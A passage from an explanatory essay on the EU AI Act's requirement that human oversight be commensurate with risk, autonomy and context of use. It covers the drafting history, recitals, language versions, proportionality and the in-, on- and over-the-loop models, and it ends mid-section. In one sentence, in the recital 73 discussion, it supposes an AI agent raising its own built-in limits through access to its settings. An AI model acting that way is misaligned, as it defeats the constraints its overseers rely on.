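# Scaling human oversight to risk, autonomy and context of use in the EU AI Act

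## What does the Act require, and what does it leave open?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Article 14 requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Oversight measures are the technical features and organisational arrangements that let people monitor, correct or stop a system. Article 14(3) requires these measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system.

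The clause requiring oversight to be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context of use gives no method for deciding how much oversight is needed, so companies have to work that out for themselves. It also leaves open the important question of whether a more autonomous system needs more human oversight or may have less.

### Which systems the duty covers

The Act sorts AI by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. At the top are nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk systems come next and face the strictest requirements, including human oversight under Article 14, which applies only to them. For chatbots, deepfakes and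 similar uses, the Act mainly requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine or looking at its work. The Act does not regulate the remaining systems, which the Commission, when preparing its proposal, expected to make up 85% of all AI systems, according to its published answers to common questions.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes by which a system can become high-risk. The first, through product safety law, covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU legislation listed in Annex I of the Act requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance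 because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not stop a system from being high-risk either. The law firm Arthur Cox reports this as one of the main points of the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification, which reason that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes one qualification, that the type and degree of human involvement can help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory. The commensurate clause applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, so "low risk" under it can only mean low for a high-risk system.

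The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers, both defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. A software house that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and the supermarket chain that hires with it is a deployer. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both.

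### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design and develop the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A system that nobody could follow or correct therefore fails this requirement, however many people the deployer assigns to watch it. Paragraph 3 scales the oversight measures up or down, but paragraph 1 does not qualify "effectively", so the natural reading is that even a light measure has to work.

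Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies "in particular" to residual risks, which persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as risk management, data quality and record-keeping. Oversight is thus partly a last layer of protection against risks that better data and testing did not remove. The words "in particular" do not limit oversight to residual risks, so a provider cannot skip it by arguing that its testing was thorough.

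Paragraph 3 contains the commensurate clause and names two kinds of measure, which the provider can use separately or together. The provider may build a measure into the system before sale, where technically feasible, or identify one that is appropriate for the deployer to carry out. In a hiring tool, a built-in measure could be a screen that shows why an applicant scored badly, with a button to restore the application. A measure for the deployer could be an instruction that a recruiter should read a sample of the rejected applications every week. In both cases, the provider has to identify the measure before the system reaches the market, and therefore before seeing how any particular customer will work with it.

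Paragraph 4 turns to the people who do the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they can do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
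- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The overseers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so Article 14 contains a second sliding scale beside the one in paragraph 3. The text does not specify whether proportionality lets a provider drop an ability or only limit it. Some variation seems unavoidable. A surgical robot needs a way to stop safely mid-movement. For a tool that ranks applicants overnight, stopping means little more than not running it, and the power to override the ranking matters far more.

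### The three factors in a hiring tool

The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a good test case for the clause, a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool analyses CVs and other data, compares them with job descriptions or past hiring decisions, and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters may review and override any of these results. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

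Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the hiring tool, the provider has to estimate how often good applicants will be ranked near the bottom for bad reasons, which applicants these will be, and what they stand to lose. The Commission worries that the tool could push down or exclude women, men or people with disabilities. The provider can at least test for the probability of harm by comparing error rates between groups, but severity is harder to measure. Losing one interview is a smaller harm than being overlooked for every vacancy that a large employment agency handles, but discrimination also injures a fundamental right, and that injury has no natural unit.

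The level of autonomy is how far the system acts without human involvement. In one version of the tool, the software sorts the applications and a recruiter opens every file. In another, the software sends a rejection to everyone below a cut-off score before a recruiter has looked at their applications. Both versions could use the same model and produce the same scores. The Commission's employment examples include a highly autonomous system on an online tutoring platform. The software suspends a tutor's account for a month once the tutor's score has stayed below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and later deactivates the account permanently if ratings do not recover.

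The same page also has examples in which autonomy on paper differs from autonomy in practice. With a background-check tool, human review is formally part of the process, yet the output heavily influences who advances. A ride-hailing platform formally has human oversight of drivers' pay, but the algorithm alone sets the pay and appeals rarely change anything. The clause refers to the autonomy of the system, which points to measuring autonomy by the design, but the European Commission also looks at the practice when it classifies these examples. A provider that counted only the formal design would treat the ride-hailing system as less autonomous than it is.

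The Act has no separate rules for AI agents, which carry out actions as well as producing text or scores. The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover them. Human oversight of an agent that screened applicants, wrote to them and arranged interviews would therefore depend on the same three factors as oversight of a simple ranking tool, though the agent's level of autonomy would presumably differ.

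Context of use covers the setting, the task, the people who use the system and the people it affects. The Act does not define the phrase, but its definition of a system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider can at least start from that description. In another of the Commission's examples, caseworkers at an employment agency may rely heavily on the system to get through large volumes. They have much less chance of noticing a mistake than a specialist recruiter with twelve applications and an afternoon to review them, even though the software and its formal autonomy are the same.

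The factors also overlap. A larger volume of applications changes the context and increases the number of people an error can harm. Caseworkers who accept every ranking make the tool more autonomous in effect, regardless of how its manual describes it. Article 14 does not specify whether a provider should count such a fact under one factor or several.

### What is missing

The most obvious gap in the Act is the lack of a scale for matching oversight to risk, autonomy and context of use. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", but it does not list the levels or attach any oversight to them. It does define risk, but Article 14 does not specify which measures a given probability and severity of harm require. A provider that has carefully assessed its hiring tool on all three factors must still decide whether a recruiter should check every rejection,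 one in twenty, or only those that applicants contest.

Article 14 also doesn't weight the factors or say what to do when they pull in different directions. Suppose one tool only suggests a shortlist, but for senior hospital posts, where a biased ranking could damage a career. A second tool rejects applicants on its own, for a weekend job as a festival steward. Article 14 leaves room to argue that the hospital tool needs stronger oversight, because the more severe harm should take priority, or that the festival tool does, because no human can catch an error before it harms an applicant.

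Paragraphs 1 to 4 also do not prescribe a particular form of human involvement. They do not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, or state that watching from a distance is enough. The five abilities include overriding an output, but this does not mean that a person must consider doing so every time. Only paragraph 5 sets a minimum number of people. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions.

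There is a fair case for this openness, because the same article has to cover surgical robots, exam scoring and border control, and any fixed table of measures would suit some of them badly. But the provider must judge in advance how much oversight is commensurate, and may have to defend that judgement later to an authority that weighs the factors differently. The provider cannot conclude that a high-risk system needs no oversight, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight of every such system. It also cannot leave the whole question to deployers, because paragraph 3 makes the provider identify the measures, including those that deployers will carry out.

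### When the duties apply

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to systems that are high-risk under the product route. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The legislators delayed it mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities.

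The amending regulation postponed Article 14 without rewording it. Its list of changes goes from Article 11 to Article 17. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks new and amended passages, does not mark Article 14.

The amendments change which systems Article 14 will cover. It no longer applies directly to machinery, which has moved to another part of Annex I. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where sector law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

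Older systems get a grace period. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model to private employers without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030. A lot of hiring software could therefore remain exempt from the commensurate clause for years after the clause applies.

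The European Parliament and Council also kept the Commission's task of issuing guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. Those guidelines would be the place for an official explanation of "commensurate". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines.

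## Where did the clause come from, and what do the recitals add?

The drafting history and the recitals (the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble that explain its purpose) are the best official evidence of what "commensurate" means until the Commission publishes guidelines on Article 14. They show fairly clearly that a provider has to do more when the risk is greater, and that it may vary the means of oversight as long as the oversight works. They do not show whether a more autonomous system needs more human oversight or may have less.

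### Four forms of oversight in 2020

The idea that high-risk systems need different amounts of oversight is older than the Act. The European Commission included it in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a policy paper that came out 14 months before the legislative proposal. The Commission planned new requirements for high-risk applications only, but expected the appropriate type and degree of human oversight to vary even among those. It gave four examples of the forms that oversight could take:

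- A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect. The Commission's example was an application for social security benefits, which only a human may reject.
- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards. A system might reject a credit card application on this basis.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can intervene or switch it off, for example with a stop button in a driverless car.
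- The developer builds limits into the system at the design stage. A driverless car might stop when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable, or always keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front.

All four could work for a hiring tool. A recruiter could approve every rejection before it goes out, review a rejection when the applicant complains, or watch rejections as they come in and pause the tool if something looks wrong. Or the developer could prevent the tool from rejecting anyone whose CV it failed to read properly, so that no one would have to do anything while the tool runs.

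The systems in the first two examples both turn down applications, but the Commission wanted a human to approve the decision beforehand for benefits and accepted later review for credit cards. It did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that benefit applicants have more to lose, since someone wrongly refused benefits may be unable to pay the rent while waiting for a review. That would fit the Commission's general test, under which oversight depends in particular on the system's intended use and its effects on the people and companies concerned.

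Of the three factors in the commensurate clause, risk and context of use have a clear precedent in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, but autonomy does not. The White Paper's four forms of oversight leave the machine different amounts of freedom, but the Commission presented that freedom as a result of the choice of oversight and did not list it among the factors that should determine the choice. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, nevertheless trace the level of automation back to the White Paper as well.

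The Commission also promised in the White Paper to specify the requirements further, to give everyone who had to comply a clear benchmark. It did not do so for the amount of oversight. The 2021 proposal for Article 14 did not include the four forms, and Griesel and Matschak regret that neither the Commission nor Parliament developed them.

According to Griesel and Matschak, the Commission wrote in its 2021 review of its AI plan that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and that a human should always make the final decision. This is stricter than Article 14, which has no such rule for these fields.

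The 2021 proposal did contain a more general adjustment, though it again left out autonomy. Article 8(2) required providers to take into account the system's intended purpose and the results of risk management when meeting every requirement for high-risk systems, including oversight. A provider of a hiring tool could therefore have argued from the start that its oversight should fit recruitment.

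### What Parliament wanted and what survived

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document dated 24 November, sets out the competing versions of Article 14 side by side. The table shows these versions alongside the final text. The paragraph 3 column shows how each version scales the oversight measures, and the paragraph 4 column shows how it scales the abilities that overseers must have.

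| Version | Paragraph 3 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No scale | "as appropriate to the circumstances" |
| Council position, December 2022 | No scale | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | "take into account the specific risks, the level of automation, and context" | Same as the Council |
| Draft agreement, November 2023 | "commensurate to the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" | Same as the Council |
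| Final text, 2024 | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, first added the word "proportionate" to Article 14, but applied it only to the overseers' abilities. It added no scaling requirement to paragraph 3. The "commensurate" clause comes from the amendments that the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 14 June 2023 and published the following January. Griesel and Matschak call proportionality the core of Parliament's position on oversight.

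Parliament wanted to scale human oversight in two paragraphs. Its version of paragraph 1 would have required that people can oversee a system effectively "as proportionate to the risks associated with those systems". Its version of paragraph 3 would have required oversight to take into account the specific risks, the level of automation and the context.

Negotiators settled the present wording in the autumn of 2023. An earlier edition of the comparison, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 25 September, does not list Article 14 among the articles ready for confirmation. By 24 November the draft agreement contained the new clause, marked green to show that it needed only formal approval, and the clause was not among the twelve topics left for politicians to resolve at the next negotiating round on 6 December. In the November document, most of the agreed passages in Article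 14 are attributed to one institution's version, but no source is given for the opening of paragraph 3. That opening matches neither side's text, so the negotiators probably wrote it themselves.

The change to paragraph 1 matters most. Under Parliament's version, a provider could have argued that a modest risk calls for only modestly effective oversight. The final paragraph 1 returns almost word for word to the 2021 text and requires effective oversight without qualification, while paragraph 3 scales "the oversight measures" to risk, autonomy and context of use. The provider of a hiring tool may therefore choose a measure such as checking a weekly sample of rejections instead of every one, but the sample must be large enough for someone to notice if the tool rejects women twice as often as men.

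The negotiators may simply have seen two overlapping scales and merged them without giving the word "effectively" much thought. The November document gives no reasons either way. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepts a provision's origins as evidence of its meaning, as it did in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), but origins without stated reasons are fairly weak evidence. Here they only confirm what the final text already suggests.

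The negotiators dropped Parliament's scaling requirement from paragraph 1 but made its wording in paragraph 3 stricter. Under Parliament's wording, a provider could have taken the level of automation into account and still chosen a weak measure. The final text requires measures to be "commensurate" with the risks, autonomy and context, so an authority can compare a measure with these and find that it falls short.

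The final text also omits an addition that Parliament wanted in paragraph 2, which describes the aim of oversight. Besides residual risks, the addition would have emphasised decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It would have covered a tool that sends out rejections by itself, but not one that only suggests a shortlist. This would have been the clearest sign in Article 14 that oversight matters most where a system decides alone. Without the addition, paragraph 2 can't be cited in support of that idea, but the omission does not prove that the legislators rejected it, since they may have thought the existing data protection rules on automated decisions sufficient.

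The remaining changes are smaller. The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Parliament preferred a sufficient understanding of the relevant ones, and the final text requires people to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Griesel and Matschak explain that Parliament made its change because hardly anyone could fully understand a partly autonomous system. In paragraph 4, the last round of editing removed the words "to the circumstances" after "proportionate". The final text therefore does not specify what the overseers' abilities must be proportionate to, though the three factors in paragraph 3 are the obvious candidates.

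### From "automation" to "autonomy"

Parliament's version listed the level of automation as a factor, while the final text lists the level of autonomy. The simplest explanation is that the change matched the clause to the Act's definition of an AI system, which already uses the word "autonomy".

However, automation usually describes how much of a task a machine does in place of a person, whereas autonomy describes how independently the machine does it. Suppose two hiring tools reject applicants without a recruiter's approval. One scores applicants against ten criteria the employer has chosen and weighted. The other works out its own criteria from past hiring decisions and revises them every month. Both automate the rejection completely, but the second acts more independently of the employer. The provider could have treated the two tools alike on this factor under Parliament's wording. Under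 the final wording, one could argue that the second tool is more autonomous and that its oversight should reflect this.

Engineers sometimes use "autonomy" far more narrowly. Griesel and Matschak describe a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms, that reserves the highest level for systems that can change their own goals or area of use without outside control. A system that performs its entire task unaided is one level lower, called complete automation. If autonomy in Article 14 meant only the highest level, almost no hiring tool or medical device would have any, and one of the three factors would rarely affect the oversight required.

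Recital 12 rules out that reading. It explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. Autonomy in the Act is therefore a matter of degree, and every AI system has some. The explanation follows one that Parliament had proposed for recital 6 of the draft, but the final text replaces Parliament's human "controls" with human "involvement", which could matter.

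A recruiter who clicks "approve" on 400 of a hiring tool's rejections in an hour is involved in the decisions but has little control over them, so the tool would count as quite autonomous under Parliament's wording. Under recital 12, the provider can point to the clicks as human involvement and claim a lower level of autonomy. An authority could reply that the recital also mentions the ability to operate without intervention, and that this tool would work just as well without the recruiter. The authority's argument seems better, because otherwise a provider could lower a system's level of autonomy by adding a button. Still, the recital's wording leaves room for the provider's argument.

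Recital 12 also leaves unclear when a provider should assess autonomy. If autonomy means independence from human involvement, every approval step the provider adds lowers the level of autonomy that is supposed to help determine how much oversight the system needs. The sensible order is probably to assess what the system could do with no oversight, choose the measures, and then check whether they suit the system with those measures in place. The Act does not prescribe an order.

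### "Commensurate" in four languages

"Commensurate" ordinarily means corresponding in size or degree, as when a salary is commensurate with experience. The European Commission uses "proportional" instead in its short summary of Article 14, though it notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

The Act exists in all 24 official EU languages, and each version has equal authority, even though the negotiators worked on an English text. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions. It had already held in *Bouchereau* (1977) that where the versions diverge, courts must interpret the provision in light of the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

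The French and Spanish versions require measures that are *proportionnées* and *proporcionales* to the three factors, both of which mean "proportionate". The German version uses *angemessen*, which is closer to "appropriate" or "adequate". German has a separate word for the legal idea of proportionality, *verhältnismäßig*, which the German text uses beside *angemessen* in paragraph 4, while paragraph 3 uses only *angemessen*.

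The German wording of paragraph 3 does not rule out a reference to the legal principle of proportionality, because German lawyers also use the noun *Angemessenheit* for the last step of the proportionality test, which weighs a burden against its benefit. The French and Spanish versions also point towards proportionality. The versions are compatible if the clause requires a reasonable match between the measures and the three factors, and this reading does not conflict with the purpose of Article 14.

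The French and Spanish versions do not settle whether oversight must increase with the level of autonomy. They require it to be proportional (*proportionnée* in French), and if one quantity is proportional to another, the two rise together. But the same word also governs the context of use, such as a hospital or a supermarket, which is not a quantity. There it can only mean that the measures must suit the context, and it could mean the same for autonomy. If so, a provider might suit its measures to a highly autonomous system by adding reviewers, or by relying on built-in limits because no reviewer could keep up with it.

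The clause uses the same grammar for risk and autonomy, but it is much clearer that greater risk calls for stronger oversight. Paragraph 2 says that oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, so it would be strange if a greater risk justified weaker measures. Article 14 contains no comparable statement about autonomy.

### Does the clause only limit the burden?

In EU law, proportionality is mainly a limit on public power. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties. The Court of Justice gave the standard test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming. A measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, which means the authority has to choose the least onerous of the suitable measures. Its disadvantages must not be excessive in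 relation to the aim.

If the word "commensurate" brought in only this test, the clause would protect providers from excessive demands. There is some support for that view. In the White Paper, the Commission justified its risk-based approach as a way to avoid a disproportionate burden, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Article 14(5) uses proportionality only to waive a requirement. The two-person check on biometric matches does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate.

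The wording of paragraph 3 makes it very hard to read the clause as only a cap. The oversight measures "shall be commensurate", which is a duty on the provider. If the clause set only an upper limit, a provider could breach it only by doing too much, for example by letting recruiters check more rejections than necessary. Such a duty would do nothing to prevent or minimise risks, so the clause must also require more oversight where more is needed.

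A comparison with Article 17, on quality management, supports this. Article 17(2) lets providers implement their quality management in proportion to the size of their organisation. Parliament added a requirement, kept in the final Act, that they still maintain the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. The legislators wanted to spare smaller companies here, and they named size as the reason and set a minimum. Article 14(3) mentions neither the provider's size nor its costs. A start-up with six employees and a multinational that sell the same hiring tool for the same use therefore owe the same level of oversight under the clause.

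Griesel and Matschak also read the idea as allowing both stricter and lighter oversight. In their view, the flexibility in the White Paper makes it possible to impose high requirements where a use is particularly risky or threatens fundamental rights. They add that there is limited room for lighter requirements, since every system under Article 14 is already high-risk, and that demands on oversight will generally have to be high.

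They expect the test to evaluate mainly the advantages and disadvantages of the AI application, which is harder to accept. The three factors in the clause do not include advantages, and the Act's definition of risk does not subtract benefits. Finding tumours early may be an excellent reason for a hospital to use a system, but it does not make a missed tumour less harmful, so it is hard to see why it should reduce the oversight.

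The general principle of proportionality still applies, because national authorities must respect it whenever they enforce EU law. The clause sets the level of protection that the provider must reach, but under the general principle an authority cannot insist on a way of reaching it that is more burdensome than necessary. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 1,000 applicants a week, and an authority wants a recruiter to read every rejected application. The provider proposes that a recruiter read only the 150 closest to the cut-off score. If the provider can show that this catches as many wrongful rejections, the authority should accept the lighter measure, because the heavier one is not necessary. If the tool's worst mistakes concern applicants far below the cut-off, for instance because it misreads foreign degrees, the provider's proposal fails as unsuitable.

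The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* pairs the article with recitals 66 and 73. In recital 66, the legislators state that the requirements for high-risk systems are necessary and that no measures less restrictive of trade are reasonably available. This is a proportionality argument for having an oversight requirement at all. It would help the EU defend Article 14 against a legal challenge, but a provider can't use it to choose between 150 applications and 1,000.

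### What the recitals add

None of the recitals settles whether oversight should rise with autonomy, and even one that clearly did would have limited force. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) added that a preamble cannot justify interpreting a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

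The recitals are most useful where the articles are vague, as with the word "commensurate". An authority may use a recital to choose between two plausible readings of the clause, but it may not fine a provider for ignoring a recital if the provider has complied with the article.

*Recital 73* covers human oversight. It calls for measures to ensure, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override, that it responds to its human operator, and that the people assigned to oversight have the necessary competence, training and authority. The built-in constraints are close to the fourth form of oversight in the White Paper. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might block rejections above a daily limit until a recruiter releases more. The limit is useful only if the software cannot raise it by itself, which becomes a practical concern when an AI agent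 has access to its own settings.

The recital also calls for mechanisms that guide the overseer on "if, when and how to intervene". A recruiter who faces 1,000 rejections with only an override button would not know where to start. Under the recital, the provider should help, perhaps by flagging applications with low-confidence results or by warning the recruiter when the rejection rate for one group suddenly rises. An authority could reasonably treat such guidance as part of effective oversight.

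The recital qualifies these suggestions with "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". It does not connect any of them to the three factors, probably because of its age. The passage on built-in constraints and trained overseers was already in recital 48 of the 2021 proposal, two years before Parliament proposed a scale for paragraph 3. The legislators later added other passages, but none that explains the commensurate clause.

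Recital 73 justifies a particular amount of oversight only once, when it explains that two people must check a biometric match because an incorrect one has "significant consequences for persons". This reason rests on the severity of the harm, not on the system's autonomy, and the rule applies even if the system only proposes a match and leaves every further step to people. The Act's strictest oversight rule can therefore apply to a system with little autonomy, so a provider cannot justify light oversight by low autonomy alone. High autonomy may still add risk, and a system that acted on its own matches might need even stricter measures.

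According to the recital, the rule should also not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people may belong to the same organisation, one may be the system's operator, and automatic records of their checks in the system's logs can be enough. The legislators require more people when the consequences are severe, but try to limit the burden of involving them, much as the general principle of proportionality would suggest.

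Recital 26 explains the Act's risk-based approach, under which the type and content of the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks. Its immediate purpose is to justify dividing AI into risk levels, but the same logic can extend to differences among high-risk systems, and the commensurate clause looks like an attempt to do that. The recital therefore supports reading the clause as requiring more oversight for greater risk. It mentions only risk, so autonomy would matter under it only as far as it makes harm more likely or more severe. Autonomy would often have that effect, for example when a tool sends rejections before anyone can correct them, but a provider would have to show this for each system.

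Recital 27 refers to the 2019 ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the Commission. Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven principles, and the recital explains it partly as a requirement that humans can appropriately control and oversee a system. The guidelines are more specific than the recital. Griesel and Matschak report that the expert group made the choice and intensity of oversight measures depend on the system's application and potential risk, described three models of human involvement, and allowed more intensive testing to make up for weaker oversight. A provider can cite the guidelines as background to the clause, but recital 27 describes the seven principles as non-binding, so an authority that reads "commensurate" differently does not have to follow them.

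## What do human-in-the-loop, on-the-loop and over-the-loop mean?

The 2019 ethics guidelines are also the main EU source of the vocabulary that lawyers and engineers use to apply Article 14. Usually, a human in the loop has to act before a decision takes effect, a human on the loop watches a system that decides by itself and can step in, and a human over the loop supervises from a higher level. Article 14 uses none of these terms, and authors define them so differently that two auditors could classify the same lending process as in the loop and on the loop, each citing a respectable source. A provider that writes "human-in-the-loop" in its documentation therefore tells an authority very little, and would do better to state what happens if the human does nothing.

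### The expert group's three models

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page names human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve proper oversight. In the guidelines themselves, the expert group defined each one by what people are able to do:

- With a human in the loop, people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
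- With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation.
- With a human in command, people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all in a particular situation.

Defining the models by what a human is able to do makes them hard to apply. Suppose a bank's software grants and refuses loans automatically while an officer watches each decision on a screen with a cancel button. The officer can intervene in every decision, so this fits the group's definition of in-the-loop. Most later authors would call it on-the-loop, because the software doesn't wait for the officer to act.

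Human-in-command can be combined with either of the other two. A bank's managers are in command when they decide to use the software only for loans under €5,000. They can set that limit whether their loan officers approve every loan, monitor the software or see none of its decisions.

### One name, several meanings

"In the loop" has the widest range of meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to several fields. In aviation, the human was a user who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning people supplied feedback for training a model. The paper's own definition is broad enough to include people who label data, so someone who labels old loan files would be in the loop without ever seeing a live application. Lawyers can use the phrase just as loosely. A post on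 Verfassungsblog (2025) describes EU technology law, including the AI Act, as consistently putting humans "in the loop", meaning more or less any human safeguard.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives the common scholarly definition of "on the loop", in which a human supervises the system and intervenes only when necessary. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses the term for review after the system has acted. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines it as the supervision of low-risk systems. This last definition is the least helpful for Article 14 because it excludes high-risk systems, so it leaves no sensible way to ask whether on-the-loop oversight is enough for them.

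### Over-the-loop and Singapore's grid

"Over-the-loop", which is not among the expert group's models, is best known from a voluntary framework that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) first published in January 2019, shortly before the EU guidelines. The commentary *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (greentfrapp, 2019) summarised over-the-loop in that edition as an arrangement in which a human keeps partial control and can adjust the system's parameters.

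The second edition, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), moved the emphasis to supervision. The human monitors the system, can still adjust parameters while it runs, and can take over when the model fails or something unexpected happens. The PDPC treated "human-on-the-loop" as another name for this arrangement. The short definition in the PDPC's infographic for companies, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), mentions only the supervisory role and the ability to take over.

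The PDPC's example is a satellite navigation system that proposes routes, which the driver can change during the trip. It is an odd choice because the driver still has to steer the car along the route.

Serco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, a company glossary, uses "over-the-loop" for a more distant role: strategic oversight, in which people define the framework the system operates in. A loan officer who watches decisions arrive is over the loop in the PDPC's sense, but a person over the loop in Serco's sense may never see an individual decision. Serco's usage is much closer to the EU's human-in-command.

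The PDPC framework has two other models. With a human in the loop, no decision goes ahead without an affirmative human action. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can override it. To help companies choose among the three, the PDPC offers a two-by-two grid of the probability and severity of harm, each rated low or high.

The PDPC does not assign a model to any cell of the general grid. It fills the grid in only for one example, an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically. A bad recommendation does little harm, because customers still choose what to buy, so the PDPC concludes that the shop can leave humans out of the loop even if bad recommendations are common. The PDPC does not state as a rule that high severity and high probability call for a human in the loop, though that is the obvious extension of the example. It also gives no default for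 cases where harm is severe but rare, such as a mortgage tool that wrongly refuses one applicant in 5,000.

Besides the probability and severity of harm, the PDPC says a company may consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible. Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and keeps humans out of the loop, because nobody could review that many and a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone. Suade, which sells software for regulatory reporting, keeps a human in the loop because interpreting the results takes expertise and mistakes are expensive. Suade uses the over-the-loop model when tuning the same software to its users' preferences.

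An EU provider can use the grid's two axes, since they match the Act's definition of risk, but not the whole method. Under Singapore's method, companies weigh the risk against their commercial objectives and may end up with no human oversight. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the commensurate clause does not list commercial objectives among its factors.

### Gates and switches

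In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer the clearest way so far to resolve the confusion. They set aside the loop metaphor and ask what would happen without the human.

By their definition, a human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override the output, or change the process itself. They compare this person to a switch. The loan officer with the cancel button is therefore on the loop, even though she would be in the loop under the expert group's wording.

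The test applies to how the process runs in general. When the officer cancels one refusal, she is necessary for that outcome and momentarily hard to tell apart from someone in the loop. She differs from someone in the loop because, in all the other cases, the refusals went out without any action from her.

Baum and Laux apply the same test to a person who looks at an output and deliberately leaves it alone. The person is a gate if the output needs their sign-off, even when signing off has become routine, and a switch if it does not. Watching as a switch still has a point, because the person would have stopped a bad decision, but it does not change good ones.

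Whether a human is in the loop can differ from one decision to another within the same system. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before any driver could react. The driver can at most adjust the braking settings beforehand. Lending software could likewise need an officer's approval to grant a loan and then set the interest rate by itself.

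### When the switch can act

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement into three modes by when the human can intervene. In the synchronous mode, the person can act before an output takes effect, even if the process is slow. For example, a bank uses this mode if it holds its refusals overnight so that an officer can remove some in the morning.

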